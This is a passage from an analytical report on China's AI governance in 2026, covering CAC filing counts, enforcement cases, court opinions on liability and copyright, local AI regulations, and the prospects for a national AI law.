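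China is also revising the Measures for Internet Information Services, a State Council regulation that covers online services in general and could affect its AI rules. The CAC opened a second consultation on the regulation in July 2026, and said in its notice that officials had changed the earlier draft in response to public comments and the amended Cybersecurity Law. The regulation would grow from 27 articles to 94 and combine two decades of piecemeal platform rules, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026).

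According to the business news outlet Yicai, the draft's new section on AI services covers labelling and recommendation algorithms, prohibits companies from forcing users to use AI services, and strengthens protection for platform workers. Existing AI rules already deal with several of these subjects. Companies will have less to read if regulators repeal or shorten those rules when the revision passes, but will face another layer of rules if they don't.

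### What the filing records show

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes its counts of generative AI services about every two months. The May and June figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the September and October figures come from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The July and August figures are derived from the difference between the running totals in these two sources.

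| Period in 2026 | New services filed | New apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| May–June | 120 | 68 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 |
| Total by 31 October, all years | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings grew slowly, while registrations more than tripled between the first and last of these periods. More companies seem to be building on models that regulators have already examined, which the simpler route makes easier. The system has not stopped new services from reaching the market. But the CAC counts only completed filings and registrations, so its totals do not show how many companies gave up, how many it turned away or how long the others waited.

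The September–October filings included only one human-like interaction service, although the measures on such services had been in force since July. The measures' narrow scope may explain this, or providers may have been slow to file.

The older algorithm register is larger because it counts individual algorithms of every type. Pi and colleagues downloaded the CAC's published lists and counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. Tencent had filed the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19, while DeepSeek had filed only two. Some local governments pay companies to file, so the totals don't measure compliance alone. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each registered algorithm.

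Pi and colleagues compared this register with the UK's, using official documents and published entries from both countries. The British register covers algorithms that public bodies use, and had only about 80 records by 2025. Anyone can search it online, and its entries contain much more detail than the Chinese ones. But no regulator checks the entries, and a public body that fails to register a tool faces no formal consequences. According to one record, a police tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse was to have an impact assessment before it came into use. By 2025 the record still had no assessment and did not mention that the police had put the tool on hold, which was known only from other sources.

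The Chinese system gives regulators more power while telling the public less. Some app stores have removed apps that did not comply with the filing rules. Pi and colleagues also describe filing as a base to which regulators can add duties, as they did with labelling. This is good evidence for Zhang's claim that the rules build on one another.

The comparison does not cover whether filing makes AI services safer. Pi and colleagues could not observe how Chinese officials check the technical documents or whether they have enough staff, so a long register could result from either careful review or routine approval.

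### Enforcement and labelling

The CAC's campaign on platform algorithms shows how long it can take to put a rule into practice. The 2021 provisions on platform workers took effect in March 2022. In January 2026, the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices that platforms in food delivery, ride-hailing, e-commerce and similar sectors should avoid. It called the companies to a meeting on 3 February and told them to start applying the list, according to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026).

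In May the CAC reported tangible progress but promised stronger regulation of discriminatory order allocation, unfair pricing and excessive delivery penalties, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). Supporters can fairly call the list an example of iteration, because it adds detail to a general duty. But the 2021 text already covered order allocation, so couriers waited almost four years for that detail. The regulator that reported the progress also ran the campaign.

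Authorities other than the CAC also start enforcement cases against AI companies, sometimes without relying on the AI rules. In September 2025, China's Ministry of Public Security found that a supplier of AI training data had processed faces and other sensitive biometric data without the required privacy assessment, Procuratorate Daily reports. Local police penalised the company and ordered it to correct the problem. The Personal Information Protection Law requires such assessments, so this case is stronger evidence for the value of China's general statutes than for that of its targeted AI rules. A month earlier, prosecutors in Shanghai had found that a company's model would generate pictures of soldiers smoking or wearing revealing clothes.

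Evidence on labelling is weaker still. Procuratorate Daily cites media reports of a survey from the last quarter of 2025 by an AI governance team at an unnamed university in western China. The team found that users' "questioning awareness" of content from unknown sources had risen by nearly 40% after the labelling rules took effect. It also helped trace one piece of AI-generated fake news across borders, and reported that finding those responsible took 12 hours, compared with an earlier average of 72.

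Without the team's name, sample size or method, nobody can check these figures. They also do not measure compliance. People may become more suspicious because they have heard about deepfakes, even if companies label very little. One quick investigation does not show that investigations are generally quicker. According to the same article, many AI-generated short videos, illustrated posts and livestreams still have no label. Researchers could measure compliance by posting AI-generated files on several platforms and counting how many reach viewers with a label.

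## What can targeted rules not do, and is China now preparing a law?

The strongest objection to the incremental approach is that ministries lack the power to settle some of the most important questions about AI. The CAC can order a company to label a video, but it cannot decide who pays when an AI system injures someone, because only a law can set the basic rules of civil liability. Zhang Yi, a member of China's top political advisory body, wants a dedicated AI law for this reason. *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (Cao, 2026) reports Zhang's view that the current rules are scattered and lack coordinated oversight, while liability, ethics and rights need a unified approach.

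Supporters of targeted rules reply that China has other ways to fill these gaps. Courts can interpret existing laws, the legislature can amend them, and provinces and cities can experiment. These methods work much better for some gaps than for others.

### Civil liability

Under China's Civil Code, someone who harms another person is normally liable only if they were at fault. Articles 1165 and 1166 allow exceptions, such as presuming fault or imposing liability without it, but only where a law provides for them. A person injured by an AI system often cannot find out why it failed, and so has trouble proving that anyone was at fault. Neither the CAC nor a court can shift the burden of proof without a basis in law.

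Judges have still found many uses for the general rule. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes, covering face swapping, false chatbot answers, self-driving cars and model training. Shen Weixing, who directs an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, explains in CCTV's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that liability depends on fault, and that people who release open-source AI can be exempt because they give it away and cannot control what others do with it. If a car with driver assistance crashes, the driver, manufacturer and seller each pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if nobody can work out the shares.

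The opinions give lower courts a common approach without waiting for an AI law, but the court had to make policy choices that a legislature would normally make. According to Shen, the biggest dispute during drafting was whether the rules would hold back industry, and the fault requirement and the open-source exemption respond to that worry. The opinions also have less force than the court's binding judicial interpretations, which it issues under other titles, such as "interpretation" or "provisions". Judges can use the opinions as guidance but cannot cite them as the legal basis for a judgment.

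Amending existing laws could go further than targeted rules. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles and could set special liability rules for cars. The State Council is also preparing a revision of the Product Quality Law, according to China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). That revision could settle when software counts as a defective product, though the plan does not mention AI in connection with it.

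AI agents are harder to fit into a single existing law. Yang (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, asks whether a user must accept the consequences when an agent orders the wrong meal, and whether giving an agent a task also authorises it to make payments in the user's name. The answers involve contract, agency and consumer law.

### Copyright in training data

The generative AI measures impose a duty to respect intellectual property, but they do not settle whether training on an illustrator's pictures without permission is infringement. The CAC could not create an exception for training anyway, because a departmental rule may not reduce people's rights without a basis in higher-ranking legislation.

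In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose image generator had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. *人工智能的法律探究* (King & Wood Mallesons, 2024) cites the ruling as an early test of a generative AI provider's liability for infringement. The court used the CAC's rules to decide how much care the company should have taken. It found that the company had no proper channel for complaints, had not warned users about infringement and had not labelled the pictures. It awarded 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400) in damages.

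This case helps supporters of targeted rules, because a departmental rule that creates no right to compensation still helped a copyright holder win compensation. However, the court refused to order the company to remove the Ultraman pictures from its training data, because the company had used another firm's model rather than training its own. The ruling therefore did not settle the main question about training. Zhang Yi also notes that it is unclear whether rulings like this can serve as universal rules. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, made the more modest claim to Cao that they provide a foundation for future legislation.

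A copyright exception for AI training, however, would not require an AI law. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission and allows laws and administrative regulations to add others, so the State Council could create the exception by itself. Its 2026 plan includes preparatory work on revising the Copyright Law's implementing regulations, though China IP Law Update's translation gives no details of the changes.

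The city of Hangzhou wants to move sooner, with a draft AI regulation proposing flexible supervision that would moderately widen the fair use of copyrighted training data, as Huang (2026) reports in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节*. City officials could perhaps treat local companies more leniently under this clause, but a city cannot amend the Copyright Law, and an illustrator could still sue those companies.

### Citizens' rights

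China's general statutes already give people some rights against AI systems. Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, people can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse a decision made entirely by automated means. The Civil Code lets courts order someone, before a full trial, to stop violating another person's rights to their name, likeness or reputation. The Supreme People's Court's opinions apply this to AI. This is useful against deepfakes because, as Shen points out, they spread quickly and a judgment after a long trial may come too late.

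The remaining gaps concern how people use these rights. A victim of a face-swapped video, for example, may not know who made it or how to collect evidence. Jiangsu province's draft AI regulation would give people a clearer right to an explanation. On request, AI providers would have to explain in understandable terms any algorithmic decisions that may affect personal or public interests in fields such as healthcare, finance, justice and public administration. But a patient in Jiangsu would have a right that a patient in the next province might lack. People who spoke to Liaowang about the local drafts therefore said citizens' rights still needed national legislation.

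### Penalties and coordination

The CAC's fines are low, but the legislature can raise penalties by amending a statute, as it did with the Cybersecurity Law. *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026) describes that revision as a way to strengthen legal accountability in cybersecurity. Prosecutors can also use existing criminal law. A Shanghai court sentenced two people to four years and 18 months in prison, respectively, for developing an AI app that produced obscene content for profit, though their appeal was still pending in January 2026.

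Regulators can also do a lot without heavy fines. In July 2026 the CAC reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. These figures measure activity and do not show how many of the products came back under another name.

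Higher fines for cybersecurity violations do not automatically apply to a company that files an algorithm late or leaves out a label. Zhi Zhenfeng, who defends targeted rules, told Legal Daily that China should at some point put the requirements for algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment in legislation that ranks above departmental rules, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. The State Council could do part of this through its revision of the Measures for Internet Information Services, since an administrative regulation can set much higher fines.

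Critics also say it is unclear who is in charge of regulating AI. *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) lists this among five faults in China's AI legislation. *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (Wang Yi, 2026) finds that the scattered rules regulate some things twice and others not at all, and attributes this to the lack of a common purpose. Agencies can issue rules jointly, but a departmental rule cannot give one ministry authority over another.

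The State Council can, however, because the constitution lets it define the tasks of its ministries. Better coordination therefore depends more on a State Council decision than on a statute, though a law would make the arrangement public and harder to change. Dai Xin, vice dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that AI legislation should focus on this kind of framework, with a clear division of decision-making powers and standard procedures.

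### Wang Hongyu's phased plan

A legislative official set out an order for using these routes in July 2024. Wang Hongyu works in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the body that prepares legislation for the NPCSC. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summarises the speech, which Wang gave at a conference on internet law in Beijing. The plan has three parts:

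1. Courts and other authorities first apply existing laws flexibly through interpretation. Wang's example was whether training a large model counts as fair use of other people's work.
2. For specific uses of AI, local governments or the State Council receive authority to make rules, as China has done with connected and self-driving cars.
3. Where industry faces urgent problems that need legislation, the legislature passes "small, fast, nimble" laws or amends existing ones.

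A general AI law would cover common and fundamental issues and leave different uses to special rules. Wang also suggested adjusting the criminal law to deal with serious abuse of AI. The reasoning was largely economic. Wang warned against exaggerating early risks and said that failing to develop was itself the greatest source of insecurity. Wang's 2026 article in the journal Studies on Intelligent Society added new priorities but largely continued the earlier thinking, according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026).

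China has followed the plan's content more closely than its order. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, almost a year before the Supreme People's Court issued its opinions on AI disputes. Wang left the question of fair use in AI training to those who interpret the law, and it is still unresolved.

### Local regulations as trials

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed China's first local AI regulations in 2022, before chatbots became popular, mainly to build up the industry. Many more places followed with drafts in 2026. By mid-October, according to Liaowang, drafts in Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached their first reading. Guangzhou's draft was about to have its third, and Guangdong province and Hangzhou had consulted the public on theirs.

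The new drafts still have "promotion" in their titles, but they regulate more than the 2022 texts did. They bring together national requirements on safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling. Like the Shenzhen and Shanghai regulations, they grade AI by risk, with assessment in advance for high-risk uses and mainly disclosure and later checks for the rest. Some also deal with subjects that national rules barely cover:

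- Nanjing and Hangzhou would let companies test new technology within set limits when its risks are uncertain, and would monitor the effects of AI on jobs.
- Hangzhou would try to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs. Its draft is also the first in China with a separate chapter on open-source AI.
- When officials in Hangzhou use algorithms to help make public decisions, they would have to disclose the basic logic and keep records.

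Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told Liaowang that similar provisions in different places show a degree of consensus and could inform national legislation. But agreement between drafts is weak evidence that the provisions work, especially when the drafters borrow from the same national rules and from one another. Most of these texts had not passed by October, so they could not yet have produced the results needed to treat them as trials.

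Shenzhen offers a better example of learning from a local law. When its people's congress inspected how the 2022 regulation was working, it found that authorities sometimes put more effort into publishing lists of possible uses for AI than into getting AI used. The city then took up the congress's recommendations in new policies. But this lesson was about promoting industry, and national legislators need similar evidence about safety and liability. Cities that compete for AI companies may also be reluctant to test strict rules.

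### The official record since 2023

The government has promised an AI law before. The entries for 2023 and 2024 below come from McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024), in *Regulating AI in China*, and from Geopolitechs. The sources for March 2026 are China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026) and Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported the July statement by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning commission, and Caixin reported the NDRC's November statement.

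| Date | Body | Position on an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council | Draft AI law on its yearly plan |
| May 2024 | State Council | Draft AI law on the plan again, as a preparatory project |
| 2025 | State Council | Draft AI law no longer on the plan |
| March 2026 | NPCSC | Further research on AI legislation |
| March 2026 | Minister of justice | Faster research on AI legislation |
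| 11 May 2026 | State Council | Faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI |
| 11 May 2026 | NPCSC | Healthy development of AI as a preparatory project |
| 31 July 2026 | NDRC | Faster work on the AI Law |
| 3 November 2026 | NDRC | Faster work on a foundational, comprehensive law, together with further targeted legislation |

The change in 2025 appears to have been deliberate. That spring, Zhou Guangquan, a vice chair of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, told a forum in Beijing that China needed to regulate AI but had no immediate need for a comprehensive law. Zhou was also reluctant to borrow the EU's risk-based approach, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Some NPC delegates kept proposing an AI law, but Changhao Wei, in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*,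 found no meaningful news about such a law in that year's committee reports.

The 2026 plans use stronger language, but the law's formal position is weaker than the headlines suggest. The State Council's promise appears only in the introduction to its plan. The plan lists 14 bills to submit to the NPCSC and 28 more in preparation, and none is an AI law. It names the ministries responsible for drafting each of the 14 bills, but assigns nobody to draft an AI law. In 2023 and 2024, the State Council listed a draft AI law by name.

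The NPC Standing Committee's plan does include AI, but as a preparatory project. Under the plan, the "relevant parties" should press ahead with research and drafting, but review has no fixed date and depends on circumstances. The same entry covers taxation, online abuse and support for agriculture, while 34 other bills are on the main lists. The State Council's lists may omit AI because the legislature has taken over the drafting, but neither plan confirms this.

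The plan does allow the NPCSC to add bills that carry out the Communist Party's decisions on reform, national security or new technology, so an AI bill could be introduced at short notice. Otherwise, the next major sign of progress would be if the 2027 plan moved AI from the preparatory projects to the bills due for a first reading, which would give the promised legislation a timetable. The NPCSC's leaders approved the 2026 plan in principle in late December 2025 and revised it in April.

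The statement of 3 November is the clearest description so far of what officials want. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said the government would sum up China's experience of governing AI and speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law that would form the main structure of the AI legal system. Wang also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Officials thus plan to develop a general law and more targeted rules together, and nothing in the statement suggests the law would replace the CAC's existing rules.

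### What the expert drafts would add

Three groups of scholars have written full, unofficial drafts of an AI law. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the earliest, published in August 2023 and available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It mainly adds a dedicated regulator and licensing. A second version, from April 2024, combines a "negative list" of activities under stricter control with record-keeping, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Today's filing system, by comparison, covers nearly every AI service open to the public.

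The 2024 scholars' draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, deals more directly with liability and copyright. It sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for the misuse of AI. It would allow training on copyrighted material in most cases and protect content that people create with AI's help. The Beijing Internet Court had already recognised copyright in one AI-generated picture, and the draft would make such protection a national rule. Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting with Yang Jianjun, is also one of the main defenders of China's gradual approach.

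Zhejiang University released the newest draft on 24 September 2026. Five rounds of revision reduced it from 174 articles to 99, according to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Caixin reports that the draft addresses training on artists' work, liability for a language model's mistakes and help for victims of face-swapped videos. It also tries to reduce duplicate compliance, which would help small firms.

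Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, had proposed a different way of classifying AI a few months earlier in *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (Sun, 2026). Sun separates what a system can do from its judgement, meaning how well it can reason, explain and correct itself, and wants the law to classify systems by whether both suit the task. A capable system with poor judgement may be acceptable in a game but dangerous in a hospital. The idea is sensible, but regulators would need reliable tests of judgement to apply it, and Sun admits that the standard for judgement is vague.

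The university published version 2.0 on 7 November, about six weeks after the first. It adds detail on what AI agents may do for their users, when they may operate across different companies' apps and who is liable. A legislature would need much longer than six weeks to correct a law that had left agents out. But the CAC's existing rules do not answer these questions either.

### When would China be ready for a law?

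Zhi Zhenfeng told Legal Daily that the right time for a comprehensive law depends on whether legislators understand how AI develops, how industries actually use it, and how the present rules and regulators work. Unless they understand how industries use AI, they cannot know what to regulate or how strictly.

These conditions are reasonable but give no way to tell when China has met them. AI changes so quickly that legislators could always say they do not yet understand it well enough. The third condition should be the easiest to meet after almost five years of algorithm filing, but regulators would need to publish more about the results. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years include ownership of data and liability for harm. Departmental rules cannot settle either, so legislators will have to act on both even if they postpone a general law.

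Zhang Linghan wrote in April 2026 that China's approach was part of a transition to a more comprehensive, higher-level legal framework for AI, not "an endpoint". On this view, Zhang Linghan and critics such as Zhang Yi disagree mainly about when that transition should happen.
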